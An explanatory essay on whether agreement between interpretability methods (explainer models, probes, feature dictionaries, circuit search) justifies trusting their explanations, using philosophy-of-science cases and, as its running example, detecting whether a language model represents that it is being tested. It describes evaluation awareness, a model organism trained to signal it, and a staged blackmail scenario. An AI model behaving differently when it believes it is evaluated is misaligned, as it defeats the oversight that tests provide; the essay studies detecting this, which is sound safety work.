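# Agreement between interpretability methods as a reason to trust machine explanations of neural networks

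## What machine explanations of neural networks are and how they can agree

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Language models such as Claude and Qwen are neural networks that produce text. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what activations represent and how a network turns them into its output.

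A neural network has far too many parts for people to explain by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, report that one popular tool for splitting activations into parts usually produces 16,384 to 262,144 of them, while studies relying on manual inspection typically look at around a hundred. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used other language models to write the explanations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team gave GPT-4, the explainer model, passages on which a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL, the target model, was active, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation was scored by how well the predictions matched the true activity. Scores were mostly low, and they fell for neurons deeper in the network. The approach spread anyway,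 and its low price probably helped. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that a million explanations cost 200 dollars.

### The missing answer sheet

A machine's explanation can be wrong, and usually there is no ground truth, or independently known right answer, to check it against. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two senses of the term, what is true of the data and what the model relies on. Suppose income determines whether people repay loans, but a network trained on loan records predicts repayment from postcode. A correct explanation of that network names the postcode. The second sense is the relevant one here, and nobody can look up what a model relies on.

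Earlier explanations by human experts are a poor standard for judging machine explanations. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), they can be subjective or incomplete, and an explainer model may have memorised them. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes the practical standard that a good explanation lets an expert spot errors and make corrections that work. This standard suits a doctor overseeing a diagnostic system, but it helps less when people disagree about whether there is anything to correct.

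One such dispute serves as an example throughout. Companies test language models before release, and the results mean little if a model behaves differently under test. So people want to know when the claim "this model represents that it is being tested" is true, including when the model's text contains no hint of it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, explain why there is no known correct answer for a given prompt. Asking the model changes the input, and knowing that the prompt came from a benchmark does not show whether the model recognised it.

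To get around this problem, they trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for each prompt. The label is imperfect because it follows cues that a prompt looks like a test question and largely misses suspicion about a request's purpose, but most claims about most networks can't be checked against a label this good.

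### Four kinds of method

An explainer model uses evidence about the target model to describe it in ordinary language. The evidence may be text. Paulo and colleagues give their explainer 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which one part of the target is active, with the relevant tokens marked. The evidence may also be the activation itself, fed into a language model trained to put activations into words, which Anthropic calls an activation verbalizer. Anthropic used one in the April 2026 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In a staged conversation, a user pressed the model to buy enriched uranium on a darknet market. The model refused without mentioning any test, but the verbalizer's output included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The method assumes that such words come from the activation and not from patterns the explainer learned from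 similar transcripts, and Anthropic warns that verbalizers may confabulate. Some variants, such as natural language autoencoders, train a second network to rebuild the activation from the description. Even a faithful description may not be a causal explanation, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) classes its own output only as a readout of what an activation contains.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, chosen in advance, off the activations. It is built from examples with and without the property, and it gives any new prompt a score. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They subtracted one activation from the other, averaged the 16 differences and rescaled the result to get a direction $\hat v$. The score of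 a new prompt with activation $a$ is $a \cdot \hat v$, which measures how far the activation points in that direction. In all six models they examined, the score at the best layer distinguished benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the score correctly orders a random pair with one prompt of each kind; guessing gives 0.5.) The probe assumes that the property lies along a straight line and that the pairs differ in nothing else. Prompt length could affect the score, for instance, which is why *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

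A feature dictionary starts without a chosen property. Its usual form, the sparse autoencoder, takes in a great many activations and learns a stock of directions, called features, such that a few of them added together approximately rebuild any one activation:

$$\hat h = b + Dz$$

Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation, the columns of $D$ are the directions, $b$ is a constant, and $z$ lists how active each feature is, with nearly every entry zero. The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that whether the features match anything the network uses is a separate question. The features also have no names at first. An explainer model usually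 supplies them, so a labelled dictionary usually depends on the first method already. A suitably labelled feature that becomes active during a test would be evidence for the testing claim. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a case in which features for "fake or suspicious content" became active on emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

Circuit search asks which components produce a behaviour, and it finds out by interfering. Ablation removes a component's activity and measures the damage. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, set each of the sixteen attention heads (units that move information between positions) in a particle-physics classifier to zero in turn and ranked them by the harm done. Patching is more selective. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional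 Relation Prediction* (2026) lays out the steps. Choose two inputs that differ in one key fact, so that the network answers them differently. Run the clean one and store the activation of interest. Run the corrupted one. Then run the corrupted one again with the stored activation pasted in. With $LD$ for how strongly the network prefers the clean answer over the corrupted one, the usual measure is

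$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value near 1 means that this component alone was enough to restore the clean answer. The method produces a list of components, ideally with the connections between them. In GPT-2 small, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor to recover the attention heads that earlier work had identified for a well-studied task, working out which of two named people receives something.

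For the testing claim, the clean prompt would announce a test and the corrupted one would describe the same situation without the announcement. Researchers would then search for heads whose transplanted activity makes the model reply as it does when a test is announced. This checks whether the model uses the information, whereas a probe shows only that the information can be decoded. The method assumes that the network works the same way after it is altered, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a known counterexample in which a patch changed the answer by a route the network did not ordinarily use. Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, because a component the network uses looks dispensable if another can take over.

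### What counts as agreement

Interpretability methods produce sentences, scores, directions or lists of attention heads, so what counts as agreement depends on which two methods are compared.

| Pair | What can match | For the testing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer and dictionary | The words | The description and the labels of active features both mention a test |
| Explainer and probe | The verdict on each prompt | The description mentions a test where the probe score is high |
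| Probe and dictionary | The verdict on each prompt | The feature is active where the probe score is high |
| Dictionary and circuit search | The components | Important features belong to the parts of the network that matter under patching |
| Explainer and circuit search | The predicted effect of an intervention | The description implies that removing the activation will change the reply, and it does |
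| Probe and circuit search | The predicted effect of an intervention | Pushing activations along the probe's direction changes the reply as patching does |

Two methods can agree in one of these ways and not in another. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with a language model that judged, from the target model's written output alone, how much awareness of being tested it showed. Across prompts, the probe's and the judge's scores were at most weakly correlated, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model. Yet when the researchers steered the target model by adding the probe's direction to its activations as it wrote, the judge's score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Anyone who reports from this evidence that the probe and the text agree has to say whether they mean the correlation across prompts or the effect of steering.

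Researchers must convert the outputs of different methods to a common form before they can count matching verdicts, and the conversion involves choices. Anthropic had a language model grade each verbalizer description for signs of test awareness, with a middle category for ambiguous cases, and for its illustrative examples counted the top 5% of probe scores as positive. A different cut-off would have changed which transcripts both methods flagged. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer, but Anthropic had more confidence that the awareness was genuine where both clearly flagged the same transcript. Paulo and colleagues have a neater conversion for dictionary labels. They treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier and check whether a reader given the label can pick out the texts on which the feature is active.

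When a property is rare, raw percentage agreement can be high even if a method is useless. In the Heidari study, the judge gave a score of 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, so a detector that always returned "no" would have matched it at least 93.9% of the time. Chance can also inflate the overlap between long lists of components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that 61 attention heads were needed to account for 90% of an ordinary GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task, against 9 in a sparsified version. Two lists of 61 heads are far more likely to overlap by chance than two lists of 9, and a good measure of circuit overlap corrects for this.

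Vagueness makes agreement even easier. "This activation has to do with assessment" fits a safety test, a student's homework question and a doctor's report, so almost any two methods will agree on it. They could much more easily disagree on "The model represents this conversation as a test of itself". Atkinson and Feucht report the complaint that many of the best-scoring machine explanations are extremely vague, and Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work on descriptions that fit unrelated features equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For a feature label, that means testing it on hard negatives, which are cases that resemble true examples but lack the property. A good hard negative for the second label above would be a student who sincerely wants help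 with a practice exam.

### Repeating, varying and changing the method

People also say that results "agree" when they all come from one method. Sometimes the method is simply repeated with everything kept fixed. If a verbalizer describes the same activation twice and mentions a test both times, the phrase is less likely to be a fluke of sampling. Anthropic treats consistent mentions of a concept by its verbalizer, especially across several token positions, as solid evidence that the activations represent that concept. Checking for consistency is a reasonable guard against random confabulation, but it would not catch a fixed habit, such as describing every strange, high-stakes dialogue as a safety test. A language model could well pick up such a habit from its training.

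Variation keeps the method and changes a setting, such as the layer, the examples or the random seed. Donnelly and colleagues tried a probe of the 16-pair design on their § model. On one benchmark, it predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.931 from the activation just before the model's reasoning began, but only 0.427, worse than guessing, from the activation at the start of the reasoning. Anyone who tested only the earlier position would have thought the probe worked well. A finding that holds across settings is more reliable, and *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* averaged its ranking of heads over five separately trained networks to rule out a result that depended on one starting point. But variation doesn't test the method's assumptions, because they stay the same throughout. A dictionary feature that appears in every training run may still have the wrong label, and Lamsiyah and colleagues write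 that recurrence alone does not validate meaning.

Using a different method also changes the assumptions. A probe goes wrong if its pairs of prompts differ in something besides whether the model is being tested, while a verbalizer goes wrong if it adds unsupported details, which is a different fault. In practice, the distinction between methods is not always clear. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a shared decoder to read activations from Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen models, so four matching descriptions from it would be the results of one method applied to four models. An explainer model and a feature dictionary are nominally different methods, but if the same language model wrote both the description and the feature labels, the matching words may come from that language model rather than the network being explained.

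### How much a verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone who is unsure of a claim:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 transcripts, the model represents that it is being tested. A probe flags 120 of those 200 (60%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%), so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 60/10, or 6. Before the probe runs, the chance that the model represents being tested in any given transcript is 20%. For a flagged transcript, the chance is 60%, because the model represents being tested in 120 of the 200 flagged transcripts.

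If an explainer model run on the 200 flagged transcripts also flags 90 of the 120 genuine cases and 10 of the 80 false ones, the ratio is again 6 (75% against 12.5%), and a transcript flagged by both methods has a 90% chance of being genuine. But if whatever caused the probe's errors also causes errors in the explainer, so that it flags 90 of the genuine cases and 60 of the false ones, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 60%. The two methods agree on 100 flags in the first case and 150 in the second, and the 50 extra agreements are all shared mistakes.

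Likelihood ratios are hard to measure because they require cases in which the answer is known. Anthropic found test awareness in some form in 7.6% of the model's turns in its staged audits, and unspoken awareness in about 0.3% of turns in ordinary coding sessions. The ratio of these rates, about 25, is not a likelihood ratio because it compares two settings rather than true claims with false ones. A verbalizer that tends to describe dramatic scenarios as tests would produce the same gap, and Anthropic concedes that spurious detections could be more common in real deployments with higher stakes.

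The § model does allow a direct check. Donnelly and colleagues scored ten probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and a set of Activation Oracles, which are explainer models that answer questions about an activation. The best probe, readout and oracle reached median AUROCs of 0.661, 0.717 and 0.632 across four benchmarks. These figures are generous because each is the best of many attempts. On one benchmark, Triggers, none of the three did detectably better than chance.

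## The view that agreement between unrelated methods would otherwise be a coincidence

Some people think agreement can be convincing even when nobody has measured the likelihood ratios. They argue that if two methods work in completely different ways and give the same detailed result, the result is probably true, because otherwise the match would be an extraordinary coincidence. The argument is older than modern interpretability, and its standard example comes from the study of blood.

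### Dots in a blood platelet

"Microscopes," a chapter of the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983), develops an argument from his 1981 article "Do We See Through a Microscope?" A low-powered electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Biologists call the dots dense bodies, which means only that they show up without staining. The dots move and change density as the cell develops or becomes diseased, so they might matter to the biology of blood. They might instead be artifacts produced by the microscope.

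The obvious test was to look for the same dots with a different instrument. A good light microscope can show about as much detail as a weak electron microscope, and the dots also appeared under a light microscope with fluorescent staining. To make sure they were comparing the same spot, biologists mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices in the electron microscope, then prepared those with striking arrangements of dots for the fluorescence microscope. The dots in square P, for example, had the same arrangement in both pictures.

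This type of electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the slice, while a fluorescence microscope uses light that the stained material emits after absorbing light of another wavelength. Hacking calls these "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", and thinks it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing identical arrangements of dots that were not in the cell. He adds that nobody in a laboratory spells the argument out. His mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but knew he was wrong within five minutes of examining the finished images.

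The more detail matches, the less likely a coincidence would be. Suppose a slice has 100 places where a dot could appear, and two microscopes each show five dots. There are about 75 million ways to choose five places out of 100, so if each microscope scattered its artifacts at random, the pictures would match perfectly in about one slice in 75 million. The likelihood ratio is then so large that a rough estimate is enough. Yes-or-no verdicts contain much less detail, so chance agreement is much more common. Two methods that each flag a fifth of all transcripts at random will both flag about 4% of them.

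This calculation is wrong if the artifacts have a common cause. Both pictures were of the same slice, so damage from cutting or mounting it could have appeared in both. Specimens prepared in several ways once showed mesosomes, supposed structures in bacteria that most biologists now consider artifacts. Hacking reports the suitably narrow inference that the dots are not an artifact of the electron microscope.

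He is cautious about the general argument as well. Seeing the same structure with several physical systems gives "excellent reason" to think it real, but "not conclusive reason." The pictures don't show what dense bodies are or what they do, which biochemistry has to determine. His argument concerns only whether some dots come from the specimen or from the instrument. It is narrower than the argument that a successful scientific theory must be true because its success would otherwise be a cosmic accident, since no theory that predicts much is involved here.

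Applied to the testing claim, this reasoning would support a weaker conclusion than people usually want. If a probe and a dictionary feature respond to the same prompts, something in the network probably distinguishes those prompts. Their agreement doesn't show whether that something is recognition of a test or only of exam-like wording, just as showing that dense bodies exist doesn't show what they are for.

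### An object whose shape people already know

The metal grid supports a separate argument. Manufacturers draw a large grid in ink, label its squares with letters, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any kind of microscope shows the letters from the original drawing.

Hacking used the grid against the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that people see through telescopes but not through microscopes. Van Fraassen's reason was that an astronaut could fly to Jupiter and look at its moons directly, whereas nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium. Hacking replied that people routinely shrink the object instead. Anyone who doubts that the tiny object is a grid has to believe that the shrinking process produced something else, and that a dozen kinds of microscope all happen to make it look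 like a grid.

Nobody knew the right answer about the dense bodies beforehand, so the agreement was the evidence. With the grid, people know what is on the disc because they put it there, so looking at it tests the microscopes. An instrument that shows the letters correctly deserves more trust when it shows unfamiliar dots. This reasoning is slightly circular, since Hacking also says that microscopes confirm that the manufacturing process is reliable, but a person with good eyesight can check the large drawing without any instrument.

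### From Avogadro's number to a general rule

Philosophers' favourite example of agreement is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole (a standard chemical amount), which is about $6.02 \times 10^{23}$. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared many ways of determining it. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga, 2009) summarises how the philosopher Wesley Salmon used the case in 1984. Consistent values came from Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid), the decay of alpha particles, X-ray diffraction, the radiation of hot bodies, and electrochemistry. Salmon attributed this agreement to a common cause, namely that molecules exist and their number affects all of these experiments.

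Different methods are unlikely to agree by chance on a number with so many possible values, just as they are unlikely to agree by chance on a pattern of dots. Salmon goes further than Hacking, though, because he infers what is responsible for the agreement. Hacking says that supposing some unknown kind of thing lies behind the dots doesn't explain them.

Stegenga accepts that Perrin's arguments were convincing, but warns that historians and philosophers tend to notice successes. In ordinary research, he argues, different techniques usually conflict, and an argument from agreement then doesn't help us decide which to believe. In his example, mathematical models and some animal experiments suggested that influenza spreads through the air, while clinical experience suggested that it spreads by close contact. So the Avogadro case shows that unrelated methods can converge on the truth, but not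 how often they do.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) turned such cases into a general procedure. A researcher takes several independent ways of measuring or deriving something, finds what stays the same in their results, works out how far that sameness extends and what it depends on, and then explains the cases where it fails. Wimsatt calls whatever passes "robust", and thinks the same idea applies to the senses, experiments, mathematical models and psychological tests. Interpretability researchers who report only that two methods matched have done roughly the first two of these four steps.

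Wimsatt borrowed some mathematics from engineering to explain why several routes to a conclusion are better than one long one. Suppose each operation has a probability $p_0$ of error. A chain of $m$ steps succeeds only if every step does:

$$P(\text{chain succeeds}) = (1-p_0)^m$$

If there are instead $m$ alternative routes, and any one of them is enough, they fail only if all of them fail:

$$P(\text{all routes fail}) = p_0^m$$

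If each step or alternative has a 10% chance of error and $m = 5$, the chain succeeds 59% of the time, while all five alternatives fail together once in 100,000 attempts. Both formulas hold only if the errors are independent. Wimsatt considers failures of independence one of the most important problems for the procedure, and he says good investigators can miss them for a long time.

His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Twelve mathematical models allowed for it, but nearly all implied that it would seldom matter in nature. The biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found group selection strong enough to overcome individual selection in the opposite direction. He went back to the models and found five assumptions, of which every model made at least three and five models made all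 five. The assumptions were biologically wrong, and each on its own made group selection look weak. One amounted to letting groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction have much more effect.

Wimsatt calls this kind of agreement pseudorobustness. The agreement looked worryingly credible because the models came from many biologists, including some sympathetic to group selection, and most of their other simplifications differed. A thirteenth model of the same type would probably have made the consensus look stronger. An experiment on beetles exposed the problem.

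### Why models differ from microscopes

Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the ecologist Richard Levins, who wrote in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" were simplifying assumptions. Every usable model of a population contains some, so ecologists can't easily tell whether a result reflects biology or a simplification. Levins proposed comparing several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways.

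Levins accepted the result that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions, which three different models implied. One allowed only a few distinct habitats, another allowed a continuous range, and the third added a simple genetic system. He did not trust the result that species able to multiply fast have smaller average populations, even though two standard models implied it. In both models, the number that set how fast a population could grow also made oversized populations crash faster, which nobody had intended. Adding a term for predation could also reverse the result in the simpler model. Levins concluded that the claim "cannot be asserted as a biological fact".

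Critics later objected that a result can follow from several false models and still be false. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered with a short piece of logic. Call the common assumption $C$, the varying simplifications $V_1, V_2, \ldots$, and the result $R$. If $C$ together with each $V_i$ implies $R$, and the $V_i$ cover all the admissible possibilities, then $C$ alone implies $R$:

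$$(C \wedge V_1 \Rightarrow R),\ (C \wedge V_2 \Rightarrow R),\ \ldots \quad\text{give}\quad C \Rightarrow R$$

This shows what follows from $C$, but not that $C$ is true. Levins acknowledges this and says that observation has to guide the choice of $C$ and then test its predictions. Other philosophers have tried to draw stronger conclusions from agreement between models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one prominent attempt fails because it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't have.

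Hacking's microscopes physically interact with the specimen, whereas Levins's equations have no contact with the animals they describe. Electrons pass through the platelet, and the picture would probably look different if the dots were not there. Levins's method depends on his models sharing an assumption, but Hacking's argument would fail if his microscopes shared a source of artifacts.

Interpretability methods resemble both the microscopes and the group-selection models. A probe's score depends on the network's actual activations, as a micrograph depends on the platelet. But a probe and a sparse autoencoder both assume that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the network stores test awareness in a way that no single direction captures, both methods may find the same linear approximation, such as a direction for formal, exam-like prompts. Their agreement would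 then resemble that of the twelve group-selection models. People should check how much of the agreement comes from this shared assumption before citing it as though it came from two microscopes.

### Induction heads as the best candidate

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway", and much later the word "Mrs" appears again. Language models are good at predicting that "Dalloway" comes next, partly because of attention heads called induction heads. In the simplest account, the mechanism uses two heads. A head in an earlier layer records, at each position, which token came just before. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a position where the recorded token is "Mrs", finds "Dalloway" there, and copies it into the prediction.

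The website Mechanistic Validity offers a framework for grading claims about circuits and treats induction heads as its best example from real language models. The site names no authors, and its framework is one proposal among several. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) still calls on the field to develop guidelines together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers its own five-part framework and warns that the thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding.

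The evidence in the table comes mainly from Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the 2022 work on induction heads by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic.

| Line of evidence | What researchers found | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | On repeated sequences, the head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence | Behaviour on artificial sequences reflects the head's work on ordinary text |
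| Weights | The head's fixed parameters are suited to copying and to working with a previous-token head | The routes examined are the ones that matter when the model runs |
| Training | The heads emerge during an abrupt change in the training curve | Nothing else that changed then explains the improvement |
| Ablation | Removing the heads harms prediction on repeated text much more than on other text | The rest of the network works normally after the removal |
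| Path patching | Restoring only the route through the two heads restores the behaviour | Transplanted activity acts like naturally occurring activity |
| Other models | Similar heads occur in models of different sizes and families | A similar appearance means a similar mechanism |

Some of these methods are as different as Hacking's two microscopes. Researchers can read a model's weights without running or damaging the model, so the distortions that ablation causes can't affect what they find. A mistake in analysing the weights also wouldn't make the model worse at continuing repeated text when somebody removes a head, so it is hard to think of one error that would produce both results.

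But the table contains fewer than six independent lines of evidence. Ablation and path patching both interfere with a running network and could mislead in similar ways. Attention patterns and the search through other models both rely heavily on artificial repeated sequences. Even small variations within a method can matter. The post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an example on synthetic repeated sequences. Its author set a head's output to zero, found what looked like a neat circuit linking the head to one dictionary feature, and had half-written an account of it. The circuit disappeared when the author replaced the head's output with its average value.

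It is also unclear whether all the methods describe the same thing. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that "induction head" has two definitions. One, from a 2021 analysis of a two-layer model, refers to the two-head mechanism. The other, from Olsson and colleagues, covers any head that scores highly on two tests with repeated random tokens, one for attending to the right place and one for promoting the right token. A head can pass both tests without using the two-head mechanism, and can do something quite different on normal text. Some heads that pass also track corresponding words between sentences in different languages.

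The post also says that, even in the two-layer model, experiments at Redwood found that these heads use many more routes than the standard account includes. This conflicts with *Case Study*, which describes the mechanism as having exactly two components and an unbroken causal chain. According to an unofficial online summary of the Olsson paper, the paper's evidence was strongest in small models without the usual additional layers, and mostly correlational in large ones. Later, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reported more than one kind of induction in Llama-2-7b, with heads that handle meanings working alongside those that copy exact tokens. When researchers removed the token-copying heads, the model began to paraphrase text it would otherwise have copied word for word.

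So the agreement is good evidence that language models contain heads that continue repeated sequences, and that a two-head route produces much of this behaviour in small models. It is weaker evidence about what any particular head does in a large model processing ordinary prose, because researchers mostly used the most direct methods of examining the mechanism on small models. In large models, they mostly identified heads by their behaviour.

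### What it takes to count as "triangulated"

Mechanistic Validity has five grades for claims: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated and validated. The requirements accumulate. To reach the third grade, researchers must show that removing the mechanism does more harm than removing randomly chosen parts of the same size, that the mechanism can largely reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that its removal leaves unrelated behaviour mostly intact. They also need reliable, calibrated measurements and results that replicate. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* then lists four additions for "triangulated":

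- At least two methods with genuinely different assumptions confirm the mechanism.
- The mechanism also appears with two sets of prompts that played no part in its discovery, or in two sizes of model.
- Different search procedures return overlapping circuits, and researchers report the amount of overlap.
- The claim makes at least three independently testable predictions, and different methods have confirmed at least two.

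The framework measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten heads with eight in common have a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. The eight common heads form the "robust core", and claims about them count as better supported than claims about the other four. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* gives a similarity of 0.72 for two searches for induction heads in GPT-2 small, but cites no source. The measure also does not correct for chance overlap.

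These requirements are sensible and reflect Wimsatt's warning. Under the framework, two versions of patching count as little more than a repetition because they make the same assumptions about interventions, and a claim loses the grade if its methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. But hidden assumptions are hard to find. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, which would help with the ones researchers know about. Yet the biologists in Wimsatt's example had written their assumptions into their equations, and nobody noticed what the equations had in common until evidence from the beetles contradicted them.

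Of the 13 claims in Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, only the one about induction heads is graded "triangulated". The two claims with higher grades concern toy models. Probes and dictionary features get the lowest grade, "proposed", because finding a property in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. By this standard, even if a probe and a dictionary feature agreed perfectly about test awareness, they would support only a "proposed" claim until somebody intervened on the network.

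However, the site doesn't follow its own rules closely. *Verdicts* requires calibration for the third grade and says that partly meeting a requirement is not enough, yet *Case Study* marks the calibration of induction heads as "partial". On a strict reading, induction heads should have received only the second grade. *Case Study* also notes that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of methods for induction heads, even though they are the leading example of agreement between methods. These problems don't weaken the evidence for induction heads, but they do mean that the label "triangulated" adds little to the evidence in the table.

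### What plays the part of optics

Hacking can call two microscopes unrelated because people understand how each one works. He writes that designers know in principle what an instrument will do "just because optics is so well understood a science". The physicist Ernst Abbe worked out how microscopes form images by studying regular gratings, which are much simpler than cells. Any physics a microscopist relies on is, in Hacking's words, "entirely independent of the cells or crystals being studied", so a mistake about platelets can't affect the theory of the lens.

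Hacking thinks theory accounts for only a fairly small part of people's confidence in microscopes. In one of his examples, people first explained the field emission microscope's pictures of ring-shaped molecules as a kind of shadow. The pictures turned out to come from diffraction, but people went on trusting them. Hacking attributes much of this confidence to practice. Makers spend years removing faults from prototypes, and users learn which fringes to ignore. Users also interfere with the specimen. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go in, has another reason to believe that part is real. This confidence took time to develop. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory, quite reasonably in Hacking's view, and in the 1860s people were still arguing about globules that turned out to be artifacts.

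Knowledge of a network's arithmetic can partly support circuit search the way optics supports microscopy. Researchers know every multiplication a model performs, and they can define "attends to the token after the earlier occurrence" in terms of those multiplications. This is probably a large part of why the evidence for induction heads is so good. Nobody has a comparable definition for "represents that it is being tested".

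A probe's arithmetic is simpler still, so its score is not in doubt, but inferring the property from that score depends on the straight-line assumption, which is itself a theory about neural networks, the objects under study. Researchers can support the assumption with results from other networks, but they have no equivalent of Abbe's gratings, simpler objects on which they could test it before applying it to neural networks.

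The case for explainer models is weaker, because an explainer is itself a large neural network, like the model it explains, and nobody has a separately tested theory of how it gets from an activation to a sentence. Developers can compensate by adjusting an explainer until its output looks right. But Stegenga, citing the philosopher William Bechtel, notes that scientists often calibrate new techniques on existing ones, and that later agreement between the two is then not independent. For example, if a developer tunes a verbalizer until its descriptions match a probe's flags, we should expect them to keep matching.

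The remaining grounds for trust are practical ones, namely interfering with the network and testing methods on objects whose contents people already know. Steering along a probe's direction resembles the biologist's use of a needle, and Heidari and colleagues found that it changed how test-aware the model's text appeared. The § model is the closest equivalent to a lettered grid for the testing claim, and even the best methods tried on it did only modestly better than guessing. Matching dots would not have changed Skaer's mind so quickly if Hacking's microscopes had shown the letters on the grid that poorly.

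## The view that agreement counts only as far as errors are independent

Hacking trusted the dots because his two microscopes relied on unrelated physics. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that this is not enough. Two pieces of evidence can come from methods with nothing in common and each support a claim, yet count against it when combined. On this view, anyone who cites agreement as evidence needs to know how the two methods' errors are related.

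### Two meanings of "independent"

Philosophers who argue from agreement usually call methods independent if they use different materials, instruments or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, though "independence of means" is plainer. Whether two methods are independent in this sense does not depend on the question they are used to answer. A light microscope and an electron microscope are independent whether biologists are looking at platelets or at bacteria.

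Two methods are conditionally independent with respect to a claim if one method's verdict does not help someone who already knows whether the claim is true to predict the other's. The definition assumes this knowledge because good methods ought to agree. In an example that Stegenga and Menon take from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, a newspaper and a radio station report on the same baseball game. They will nearly always name the same winner, because both reports depend on who won. But a spectator who saw the game learns nothing about the radio report by reading the newspaper. If both outlets copied one agency's story, the newspaper would help the spectator predict the radio report, since a mistake in one would make the same mistake likely in the other.

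Write $H$ for the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for two pieces of evidence. The definition has four conditions. Each piece must support the claim by itself:

$$P(H \mid E_1) > P(H), \qquad P(H \mid E_2) > P(H)$$

The two must also be independent if the claim is true, and again if it is false:

$$P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)$$

$$P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \mid \neg H) = P(E_1 \mid \neg H)\,P(E_2 \mid \neg H)$$

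Dividing the equation for a true claim by the equation for a false one gives the likelihood ratio of the pair:

$$\frac{P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \wedge E_2 \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg H)}$$

Evidence supports a claim exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1. If two methods both support a claim, both ratios are therefore above 1, and their product is larger than either. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, the probe and the explainer each have a ratio of 6, and the product is 36.

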